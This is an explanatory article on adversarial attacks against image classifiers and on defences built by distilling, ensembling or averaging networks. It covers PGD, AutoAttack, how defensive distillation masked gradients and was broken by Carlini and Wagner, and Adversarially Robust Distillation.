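# Distilling and combining neural networks as a defence against adversarial attacks, and the difficulty of generalising across attack types

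## Adversarial attacks and the ways to derive one network from others

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a neural network give a wrong answer. Most research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. The change is often too faint for a person to notice, and the altered picture is called an adversarial example. Researchers have published hundreds of defences over the past decade, but later analysis showed many to be ineffective. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty such defences that had been peer-reviewed.

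One family of defences starts from networks that are already trained. A developer can train a new network to reproduce their outputs, combine their predictions by voting, or average their parameters into a single network. The aim may be a network that resists attack better than its sources did, or one that resists about as well and takes fewer resources to run. Some developers want resistance to several kinds of attack at once, which has proved hard to achieve because a network that withstands one kind often fails under another.

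### From pixels to probabilities

An image enters a classifier as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. The layers of the network turn that list into one score per class, and these scores are the logits. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit for class i and T is the temperature, which is normally 1. If the logits are 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck, the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%, and the classifier predicts cat.

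Training lowers a loss, a number that is large when the network's answer is bad. The usual loss for a classifier is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. At each step, the training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters (how much the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly) and shifts the parameters so that the loss falls. An attacker can instead keep the parameters fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the pixels of one image, and shift the pixels so that the loss rises. Because an image contains thousands of numbers, tiny shifts in a harmful direction can add up to a large change in the logits.

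### What the attacker may change and what the attacker knows

The changes an attacker can make to an image must be limited. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into uniform grey. The limit is usually on the size of the perturbation, which is the difference between the altered image and the original. The l1 norm measures this size as the sum of the absolute changes to all the values, the l2 norm as the square root of the sum of the squared changes (ordinary Euclidean length), and the l-infinity norm as the largest change to any single value. The perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), is the largest size the attacker may use. A norm and its budget together define one attack type. Rotations, blurs and weather effects are also attack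 types.

The budgets allow quite different images. CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, stores each photograph as 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) sets budgets for CIFAR-10 of 0.03 in l-infinity, 0.5 in l2 and 12 in l1. Shifting all 3,072 values by 0.03 uses exactly the l-infinity budget, but has an l2 norm of about 1.7 and an l1 norm of about 92, far over those budgets. Changing one value by 0.5 stays within the l1 and l2 budgets but is nearly seventeen times the l-infinity budget.

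Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) adds a grey-box case, in which the attacker does not know the architecture but has the training data, uses it to train a stand-in network, and attacks that network. This method depends on transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made against one network to fool another.

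An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the network outputs a class that the attacker chose beforehand. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), people who propose defences normally test them against untargeted attacks, because a network that resists those also resists targeted ones.

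### PGD, AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

The simplest gradient attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step: every pixel value moves by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. It usually starts from a random point within the budget and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

where α is the step size, L is the loss for the correct class y, and Π is the projection, which brings an image that has left the permitted region back into it. (The sign is the right choice for l-infinity; other norms need a different step direction. Despite the name, the loss goes up.) The extra steps matter a good deal. Gupta and Passerone took ConvNeXt-L, a modern network with about 198 million parameters, and ten classes of photographs on which it made no errors. At an l-infinity budget of 0.1, which is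 generous by the standards of the field, FGSM left its accuracy at 89.4% and PGD cut it to 8.4%.

A PGD result depends on the step size, the number of steps and the loss, and a bad choice makes a weak defence appear strong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings so that the tester doesn't have to choose them. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss based on a ratio of logit differences. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

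The variety of attacks in AutoAttack guards against gradient masking, where a defence hides the gradient that attackers follow but the adversarial examples still exist. Multiplying all of a network's logits by a large constant is enough to cause this. The network's answers stay the same, but the top probability gets so close to 1 that the computed gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero, and PGD stalls. One defended network that Croce and Hein tested classified 89.48% of the images correctly under the cross-entropy version of PGD and none under the logit-ratio version. For 48 of 49 networks from published defences, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of the networks and 30 points for eight. AutoAttack has since become the usual test for comparing defences. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, reports each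 defence's accuracy under AutoAttack, and covered more than 120 networks when *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) appeared.

Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum test. A defence can still pass because none of its four attacks exploits that defence's particular weakness, so researchers also use adaptive attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Athalye and colleagues, defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defence is complete, knowing how it works. Tramèr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to circumvent all thirteen defences they examined, although nearly all the developers had already run adaptive attacks of their own.

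Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that nobody could automate such work now looks too strong. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and Rando's group gave AI agents the paper and code of a defence and asked for a working attack. The best agent succeeded on 21% of real research implementations, and in the later conference version, a pool of agents broke 37%. Those agents ran on models from 2025 and earlier, and the share would probably be higher with models from late 2026.

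### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the defence that has best survived all this testing, and most of the networks in the chapters on copying, voting and averaging contain some of it. Mądry and colleagues state it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that most increases the loss on image x with correct class y. The developer then looks for parameters θ that keep even this loss small, which is the outer minimum. No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate the maximum with PGD. For each batch of images, the training program runs PGD against the current network, then updates the parameters on the altered images.

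On CIFAR-10, with an l-infinity budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, their network correctly classified 87.3% of unmodified images and 45.8% of images under 20-step PGD. Ordinary training of the same architecture reached 95.2% on unmodified images, so the protection reduced accuracy on them by 7.9 percentage points. The defence also held up when Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on a network from the same group, which still classified 44.04% of the images correctly.

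The network was much more accurate against weaker attackers. It correctly classified 64.2% of adversarial examples made with PGD against a separately trained copy of itself, and 86.0% of examples made against an ordinarily trained copy, barely below its accuracy with no attack. A black-box test that relies on transfer can therefore be weak evidence of white-box resistance.

Small networks trained against PGD sometimes learned nothing and gave the same class for every image, although ordinary training of the same networks worked. Anyone who needs a small robust network therefore has a reason to try another method, such as copying a large one.

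### Clean, robust and union accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Robust accuracy measured with an actual attack is an upper limit, since a stronger attack within the same budget may lower it.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, distinguish two ways to combine results across attack types: the average error over the types, and the error against an attacker who picks the worst type for each input. Union accuracy corresponds to the second and is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every type in the set. Suppose that the network classifies 5 of ten images correctly under the first attack type, 6 under the second and 7 under the third, but only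 3 under all of them. The average robust accuracy is then 60% and the union accuracy is 30%. Union accuracy can never exceed the lowest of the separate accuracies, as *S2O* (2026) notes, but it can be far lower. With counts of 5, 6 and 7, it could range from 0% to 50%, depending on which images each attack defeats.

The union figure is the relevant one for security, because a real attacker can choose which attack to use. Readers need to check how it is defined, though, because *Generalist++* (2025) uses "Union" for the average of the l-infinity and l2 results.

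Developers can train directly for robustness to the union of attack types. In *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026) do this by adding a maximum over attack types to the min-max problem above, in front of the maximum over perturbations. According to *RAMP* (2024), training on the worst case gives good union accuracy but lowers clean accuracy, while training on the average of the attack types keeps clean accuracy higher but makes union accuracy worse.

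### Copying, voting and averaging

Distillation trains one network, the student, to copy the outputs of another, the teacher. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its usual form. An ordinary training label assigns 1 to the correct class and 0 to the rest. The student instead receives soft labels, the teacher's probabilities over all the classes, which contain information about which mistakes are reasonable. In the paper's example, a BMW has only a small chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot.

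When a confident teacher puts nearly all the probability on one class, the small probabilities hardly affect the student's training. Raising the temperature makes them larger. The logits 3, 1 and 0 from the earlier example give 84%, 11% and 4% at T = 1, but 48%, 29% and 23% at T = 4. The student trains at the same high temperature as the teacher and is then used at T = 1. Hinton and colleagues also added a loss term for the true labels, with a lower weight. Gradients from the soft labels shrink in proportion to 1/T², so they multiplied the soft-label term by T² to keep the two terms in balance.

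In their experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the large teacher network made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 when trained alone and 74 when it also learned from the teacher's soft labels at T = 20. In another run, they removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. After they corrected a single bias term, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), by Papernot and colleagues, was the first paper to use distillation as a defence against attacks.

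An ensemble keeps all its source networks, called members, and combines their outputs by averaging or voting. Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech-recognition networks that differed only in their random starting values. One network alone classified 58.9% of short sound frames correctly, while the ten together classified 61.1% correctly but needed ten times the computation. An ensemble can also be the teacher in distillation, and a single student distilled from the ten networks reached 60.8%.

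Weight averaging sets each parameter of the new network to the mean of the corresponding parameters in the source networks. The sources must share an architecture for their parameters to correspond, but that is not sufficient. *Deep Model Fusion* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2023), a survey of these methods, cites a case in which averaging two independently trained networks gave an error near 90% on CIFAR-10, the same as guessing among its ten classes. Averaging works when the sources are already similar, for instance because they started from the same trained network.

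| Method | What it takes from the sources | Same architecture? | Cost per input at test time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distillation | Outputs on training inputs | Not needed | One network, as small as the student |
| Ensemble | Outputs on each new input | Not needed | Every member runs |
| Weight averaging | Parameters | Needed, and the parameters must be compatible | One network of the original size |

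### Two senses of generalisation

"Generalisation" has two meanings in this field. The first is resisting the same type of attack on new images. For example, a network that resists l-infinity perturbations of its training photographs should also resist them on new ones. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that, in experiments with up to 10,000 training images, robust error on test images fell as the number of training images grew.

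In the second sense, the attack type itself is new. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) observes that training on one attack type mainly improves resistance to that type. Testing only on that type will not show how much weaker the network is against others. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten networks from RobustBench under several norms. Their average accuracy across the norms was 12.3 points below their l-infinity accuracy, and their worst-case accuracy was 23.5 points below it. The networks trained on l-infinity perturbations were consistently weakest against l1 attacks.

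Combining networks that are robust to different attack types does not automatically produce an ensemble that is robust to all of them. Tramèr and Boneh warn that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one attack type, may be robust to neither. Zhang and Wang describe how this can happen. Under an l1 attack, the member trained for l1 may still give the right answer, while members that are weak against l1 give wrong ones and dilute its contribution to the combined prediction.

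## Defensive distillation and its failure

Papernot and colleagues published defensive distillation in 2015, and for several months it looked very effective. They reported that it cut the success rate of a strong attack on handwritten digits from about 96% to under 1%. In July 2016, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that distilled networks were about as easy to fool as ordinary ones. Distillation had made the gradient too small for the computer to represent, which stopped the attacks of the time but did not remove the adversarial examples.

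### The procedure

The method in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* has four steps:

1. Train a network on the ordinary labels, with the softmax at a high temperature T, such as 20 or 100.
2. Run this network on every training image, still at temperature T, and record its probabilities.
3. Train a second network of the same architecture, also at temperature T, using those probabilities as soft labels.
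4. Set the temperature to 1 and put the second network to use.

Papernot and colleagues kept the student as large as the teacher because they wanted to make the network more robust, not smaller. The method requires one extra training run and adds no computation at test time. Unlike adversarial training, it does not require generating adversarial examples.

### Why it was supposed to work

The main argument for the method concerns the Jacobian, the table of numbers that gives the change in each output probability per unit change in each pixel. For class i and pixel j it is

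∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ = (Fᵢ / T) · ( ∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − Σₗ Fₗ · ∂zₗ/∂xⱼ )

where Fᵢ is the probability of class i at temperature T and zᵢ is its logit. The bracket compares the pixel's effect on logit i with its average effect on all the logits, weighted by their probabilities. Because of the factor 1/T, a higher temperature gives a smaller Jacobian if the logits stay the same. Small changes to the image should then have little effect on the output.

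The finished network runs at temperature 1, though, so the factor 1/T has no effect. Papernot and colleagues expected the low sensitivity to persist because resetting the temperature does not change the weights, but they said this needed further formal analysis.

They also argue that training on soft labels should help the network generalise around the training points by keeping it from fitting each image too tightly. If a badly written 7 looks like a 1, an ordinary label pushes the network towards complete confidence in 7, while a soft label of 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1 records the resemblance. They support this argument with a theorem from learning theory about stable learning rules, but do not prove that a distilled network generalises better than an ordinary one.

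The paper also gives a reason to doubt this second argument. The student's loss is lowest when its probabilities equal the teacher's, so ideal training would reproduce the teacher, which has no special robustness. Papernot and colleagues attributed the improvement to imperfect optimisation and a limited number of training images. Later experiments with other forms of distillation found that students of non-robust teachers score 0% under attack.

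### The first tests

Papernot and colleagues tested nine-layer networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 against the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Papernot had helped to develop. JSMA is a targeted attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. It ranks the pixels by how much they would push the output towards the target class, changes the most useful ones, and repeats. The researchers took 100 test images from each dataset and tried to make the network misclassify each image as each of the nine wrong classes, which made 900 attempts per network. They counted an attempt as a failure if it had not succeeded after changing 112 input values, about a seventh of an MNIST image.

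| Training | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distilled at T = 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| Distilled at T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| Distilled at T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| Distilled at T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Distillation at T = 20 barely changed clean accuracy, which went from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST and from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10. Successful attacks on MNIST had to change much more of the image, an average of 14.08% of the input values, up from 1.55%.

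Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, then tested the defence against FGSM, which changes every pixel slightly. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, distillation at a temperature of T = 100 reduced the attack's success rate from 88.03% to under 1.5%. The defence now seemed to stop two different attacks. The original paper had argued that the defence would not start an arms race, since it was unclear how an attacker who knew about it could exploit that knowledge.

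In hindsight, one of Papernot and colleagues' measurements looks suspicious. They computed the average size of the gradient for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. It was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8 images without distillation and for 7,908 with distillation at T = 100. The factor 1/T can account for a hundredfold reduction, but not for so many gradients below 10⁻⁴⁰.

### Where the gradient went

The Jacobian argument wrongly assumes that the logits stay the same when the temperature rises. In a network trained to give good probabilities at T = 1, multiplying the weights and biases of the last layer by 100 makes every logit 100 times larger. At T = 100 the softmax divides the logits by 100, so the probabilities and the loss are unchanged. Training at T = 100 therefore tends to produce logits about 100 times larger than usual. The terms ∂z/∂x in the Jacobian grow by the same factor, which cancels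 the 1/T.

Carlini and Wagner confirmed this on MNIST. The absolute values of an image's logits summed to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100.

When the developer resets the temperature to 1, the logits stay large and the softmax no longer scales them down. For example, if a two-class network has logits of 500 and 0, the second class has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸ at temperature 1. The smallest positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the probabilities as exactly (1, 0). The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is p − y, the network's probabilities minus the correct label. If the first class is correct, the label is also (1, 0) and the gradient is (0, 0). Each pixel's gradient is a weighted sum of these two numbers, so it is also zero, and the attack has no direction to follow.

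Dividing the logits by 100 gives 5 and 0. The probabilities are then 0.9933 and 0.0067, and p − y is (−0.0067, 0.0067). The division also scales the gradient by 1/100, but the computer can still represent numbers this small. The attacker can use their signs to work out that it should lower the first logit and raise the second.

Dividing the logits by the temperature preserves their order, so the distilled network predicts the same class for every image at temperature 1 and at temperature 100. Any image it misclassifies at one temperature, it also misclassifies at the other. Resetting the temperature can prevent an attack from finding adversarial examples, but it cannot remove any.

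The soft labels did not matter much either. Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, trained a single network at high temperature on the ordinary labels and then set the temperature to 1. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, its accuracy and resistance to attack matched those of the full procedure. This fits the first results, in which distillation at T = 1 gave almost no protection. It also counts against the generalisation argument, because ordinary labels contain no information about which classes resemble each other.

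### Carlini and Wagner's attacks

Carlini and Wagner repaired JSMA in the first of two papers, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016). The version that Papernot's group had used against distilled networks relied on the gradient of the softmax output, which had vanished. Their originally published version used the logits, but it failed because it treats a change in any logit as equally important. Moving a logit from −100 to −90 has practically no effect on the probabilities, while moving the largest one from 10 to 0 has a large effect. With logits 100 times larger, irrelevant changes can outweigh the ones that matter.

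The main repair to the attack was to divide the logits by T before the softmax and use the gradient of the result. On an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, the repaired attack reached its target class for 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner point out that the comparison is a little unfair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

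For the second paper, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, designed new attacks that avoid the softmax altogether. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

size(δ) + c · max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ , −κ )

where t is the target class and the z are the logits of the altered image. The inner difference is the lead that the strongest other class has over the target. With κ = 0, the second term reaches zero as soon as the target class draws level. The constant c sets the balance between a small perturbation and a successful one, and the program finds a good value by binary search. For logits of 500 and 0 and the second class as target, the lead is 500, and its gradient with respect to the logits is (1, −1). That gradient would be the same for logits of 5 and 0, so large logits give no protection.

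Carlini and Wagner built versions for the l2 norm, the l-infinity norm and l0, which counts the changed pixels. All three found an adversarial example for every image they tried, on ordinary and distilled networks alike. The average size of the perturbation, with a randomly chosen target class and pixel values between 0 and 1, was as follows:

| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
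| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| l0 (pixels changed) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| l2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| l-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no value. This is clearly right on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 distillation helped somewhat, nearly doubling the l2 and l-infinity perturbations that an attack needed. But the l-infinity perturbation was still only 0.023, or about 6 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, which is within the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8 and hard to see.

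They also repeated the temperature experiment on MNIST. JSMA's success rate dropped quickly as T rose from 1 to 100, as Papernot's group had found. With the new l2 attack, the average perturbation was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05). A higher temperature made JSMA less effective without making the network more robust.

Dividing the logits by T made an older optimisation attack work again, but FGSM still failed, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

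### Attacks that bypass the gradient

An attacker can also fool a distilled network without using its gradient. Papernot and colleagues demonstrated this against their own defence in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). The distilled network misclassified most of the adversarial examples they had made with FGSM against a substitute network. The paper also introduced the term "gradient masking".

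Carlini and Wagner made such transfers more reliable by raising κ in their formula. The attack then continues until the target class leads by κ, so the first network misclassifies the example with high confidence. Between two ordinary MNIST networks, nearly all examples transferred at κ = 20. Transfer from an ordinary network to a distilled one reached 100% only at κ = 40. *EAD* (2017) measured a top transfer rate of nearly 88% for the same attack with random targets, and nearly 99% for a new attack that also penalises the l1 norm. Transferring examples to the distilled network is somewhat harder, but even the lower rate is far too high for a defence.

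*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) used no gradients from any network. Its Boundary Attack uses only the class the network outputs for each submitted image, and resetting the temperature never changes that class. The attack easily found adversarial examples for distilled networks.

### The same fault in other networks

Defences other than distillation also masked gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on some form of masking.

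Gradients can also vanish by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studied networks that judge whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. These networks have only two classes and no defence, and the task is easy enough that training drives the logits far apart. For one image, ResNet-20 gave logits of 49.2 and −48.6, and the gradient was exactly zero. For a similar image, it gave 18.5 and −18.1, and the gradient was not zero. For a ResNet-20 trained on cleanly filled and empty bubbles, the gradient was zero at the first step of PGD on all 1,000 selected test images.

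The effect can make a robustness test badly misleading. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to 255 on the 0-to-255 scale can replace a filled bubble with a picture of an empty one, so no classifier can be robust. Yet an improved version of PGD left this network's accuracy at 100% when it used the cross-entropy loss, and reduced it to 0% when it used a difference of logits instead. Testers can quickly check for a broken attack by removing the limit on changes and seeing whether accuracy stays high.

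### The 2017 extension

In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) acknowledged the gradient masking and the transfer attacks, and redesigned the method. The temperature stays at 1 throughout. The second network gets an extra output for an outlier class, which is for inputs unlike the training data. The first network's uncertainty determines how much of each label goes to that class.

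To measure the uncertainty, the developer runs the first network many times on the same image with dropout switched on. Dropout removes random units from the network, so the logits differ from run to run, and their variance σ(x) is the uncertainty for image x. The new label gives the outlier class a probability of α · σ(x) / σₘₐₓ and the correct class the rest, where σₘₐₓ is the largest variance in the training set. With α = 0.9, the value in the main tests, the most uncertain image gets 0.9 for the outlier class and 0.1 for the correct one. An image with a tenth of that variance gets 0.09 and 0.91. An extra term in the loss deals with very small perturbations.

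Papernot and McDaniel tested the method only on MNIST. The defence lowered accuracy on clean images from 98.41% to 97.28%, and the network wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of them as outliers. FGSM, JSMA and a Carlini–Wagner-style attack fooled the undefended network on 90.8%, 92.2% and 96.0% of images, respectively. The defended network correctly classified or flagged as outliers a large fraction of the FGSM and JSMA examples with an l2 norm below 4. The Carlini–Wagner attack still succeeded when κ was between 2 and 2.5.

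Some evidence suggested that the new version did not mask gradients. If it had, examples transferred from another network should have worked much better than direct attacks, but the two worked about equally well in these tests. Papernot and McDaniel call their evaluation preliminary, though, and they used general-purpose attacks rather than an adaptive attack designed around the outlier class. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends a new adaptive attack whenever someone modifies a defence.

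Independent tests of the extension are hard to find, so its strength is unknown. It did not restore the reputation of defensive distillation, which *Quantum-Enhanced Adversarial Robustness in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as no longer a reliable defence by itself.

### Targeted and untargeted attacks

Katzir and Elovici argue that defensive distillation stops untargeted attacks but fails against targeted ones, however simple. They reject the explanation, given in many accounts, that the Carlini–Wagner attack broke the defence because it was sophisticated.

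Their reasoning starts from the gradient p − y. An untargeted attack such as FGSM raises the loss for the correct class. On a distilled network, p almost equals the correct label, so the gradient vanishes. A targeted attack lowers the loss for the class it wants, so y is the target's label. For logits of 500 and 0 with the second class as target, the gradient is (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1, −1). This is as large as the gradient can be, because the distilled network gives the target class almost no probability.

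In tests on pairs of MNIST digits, ordinary FGSM and its multi-step version failed against a network distilled at T = 30. The targeted versions of both succeeded, as did the Carlini–Wagner attack. Ross and Doshi-Velez had already noticed in 2018 that targeted FGSM gets past defensive distillation, but had not explained why.

JSMA fails against defensive distillation even though it is a targeted attack. Katzir and Elovici explain that it changes pixels in pairs, one to raise the target class's probability and one to lower the correct class's. The gradient for the second pixel has vanished, so the attack finds no suitable pair and stops.

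This explains well why particular attacks failed. The broader claim that the defence is "highly effective" against untargeted attacks is wrong if it means that the network resists an attacker who would accept any error. With two digits, targeted and untargeted attacks have the same goal, because the only wrong answer is the other digit. Targeted FGSM found adversarial examples in that setting, so untargeted FGSM missed examples that existed. With ten classes, an attacker who would accept any error can run a targeted attack towards each of the nine wrong classes and keep the smallest perturbation. Carlini and Wagner did this on their distilled networks and succeeded on every image.

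An untargeted attack does not have to use the cross-entropy either. The logit difference that worked on the ballot networks was untargeted. Defensive distillation blocks only attacks that compute the cross-entropy in 32-bit arithmetic on logits that have not been rescaled.

### The claim that blocking targeted attacks prevents learning

Katzir and Elovici also conclude, much more broadly, that blocking targeted attacks means making the network "untrainable". They note that the numbering of the classes is arbitrary and that a network can learn any assignment of labels to images. To do so, it needs a large gradient whenever its answer disagrees with the label. A targeted attack computes the loss as if the target class were correct, just as training would if someone relabelled the image. Any defence that removed this gradient would therefore also stop the network from learning. Katzir and Elovici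 repeat the claim in the journal version, *Gradients Cannot Be Tamed* (2021).

The argument confuses two gradients. Training uses the gradient with respect to the parameters θ, and an attack uses the gradient with respect to the pixels x:

∂L/∂θ = (∂z/∂θ)ᵀ (p − y)  and  ∂L/∂x = (∂z/∂x)ᵀ (p − y)

Both gradients contain the factor p − y, and Katzir and Elovici are right that this factor has to be large when the label disagrees with the prediction. But their other factors differ. ∂z/∂θ measures how far the logits move when a parameter changes, and ∂z/∂x measures how far they move when a pixel changes. A network can have a large ∂z/∂θ and a small ∂z/∂x.

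The simplest case is a single logit z = w · x, the sum of the pixel values multiplied by their weights. Its gradient with respect to the weights is x, and its gradient with respect to the pixels is w. Suppose each of the 3,072 weights for a CIFAR-10 image has magnitude 0.001. An attacker who may change each pixel value by 0.03 can then move the logit by at most 3,072 × 0.03 × 0.001, or about 0.09. Training can still update the weights at full speed, because their gradient depends on the pixel values rather than on the size of the weights.

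A network can also be robust while its gradient is nonzero and fully visible to the attacker, because robustness requires only that no perturbation within the budget changes the predicted class.

Adversarially trained networks show that this happens in practice. The network of Mądry and colleagues reached a clean accuracy of 87.3% on CIFAR-10, and a network from the same group kept 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack. AutoAttack includes targeted attacks, as *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) notes, so those attacks failed on at least 44.04% of the images. *Busting the Paper Ballot* cites a more recent defence that reached 70.69% on CIFAR-10 under white-box attack. A better attack might lower these figures, but they are far from the zero that the untrainability argument implies.

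Training for robustness can certainly be harder, as the small networks that learned nothing against PGD show, but larger ones did learn.

Katzir and Elovici's argument does hold for a defence that erases the loss gradient for every label, since nobody could train such a network further. They suggest that researchers look for ways to obstruct a network's ability to learn after training it. An attacker could get around such a defence as easily as around defensive distillation, by making adversarial examples on a substitute network whose gradients are intact.

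## Adversarially Robust Distillation: copying a robust teacher

Defensive distillation copied an ordinary network, which was not robust. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) used a teacher that had gone through adversarial training. They also gave the student attacked images and trained it to match the teacher's outputs for the clean versions. On CIFAR-10, small networks trained this way were more robust than adversarially trained networks of the same architecture. In later tests with AutoAttack, the advantage was roughly 2 to 3.5 percentage points.

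Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD) is meant for phones and other devices with little computing power. The usual student, MobileNetV2, has about 2.3 million parameters. It has 5% as many parameters as the largest teacher in the experiments, a WideResNet-34-10, and needs 1.4% as much arithmetic per image.

### The loss and the training loop

ARD looks for student parameters that minimise the average, over training images x with correct class y, of

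α T² · KL( student(x + δ), teacher(x) ) + (1 − α) · CE( student(x), y )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two sets of probabilities p and q, it equals Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ), which is zero only when they are identical. The first term therefore penalises the student for any difference between its output on the attacked image and the teacher's output on the clean image. Both networks use temperature T in this term, which is multiplied by T² as in Hinton's version. The second term is the ordinary cross-entropy (CE) on the clean image. The weight α balances the two terms, and most of the experiments use α = 1, which removes the second.

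The perturbation δ is the one within the budget that most increases the student's own cross-entropy for the correct class. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run 10 steps of PGD against the current student on a batch of images, with an l-infinity budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale.
2. Get the teacher's probabilities for the clean versions of those images.
3. Run the student on the attacked versions and compute the loss.
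4. Update the student's parameters and leave the teacher's unchanged.

Ordinary adversarial training uses the same loop but trains the network towards complete confidence in the correct class. Goldblum and colleagues also tried giving the teacher the attacked image, but both clean and robust accuracy fell.

### What plain distillation passes on

"Adversarially Robust Distillation" first measures how much robustness a student gains from clean images alone, before testing the new loss. The table gives robust accuracy under 20-step PGD for several teachers and their MobileNetV2 students. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that combines cross-entropy on the clean image with a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked versions.

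| Dataset and teacher | Teacher | Student, plain distillation | Student, ARD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary ResNet-18 | 0% | 0% | 44.61% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained ResNet-18 | 44.46% | 38.21% | 50.22% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained WideResNet | 45.75% | 5.46% | not reported |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES WideResNet | 56.61% | 21.69% | 50.42% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarially trained WideResNet | 28.36% | 1.30% | 27.64% |

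The ordinary teacher had a clean accuracy of 94.75%, and its student reached 93.53%, but PGD fooled the student on every image. With the robust ResNet-18 as teacher, the student kept most of the teacher's robust accuracy, although it was trained without attacked images. Unlike in defensive distillation, temperature had little effect on robust accuracy, which was 35.44% at T = 1 and between 38% and 39% at every setting from 10 to 100.

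This inherited robustness is fragile. Giving the true labels a weight of 1% reduced the student's robust accuracy from 38.21% to 28.36%, and a weight of 5% reduced it to 9.65%. Clean accuracy rose from 76.86% to 91.58% over the same range. Random crops and flips of the training images helped because they trained the student on the teacher's output at more points. Without them, robust accuracy was 32.05%.

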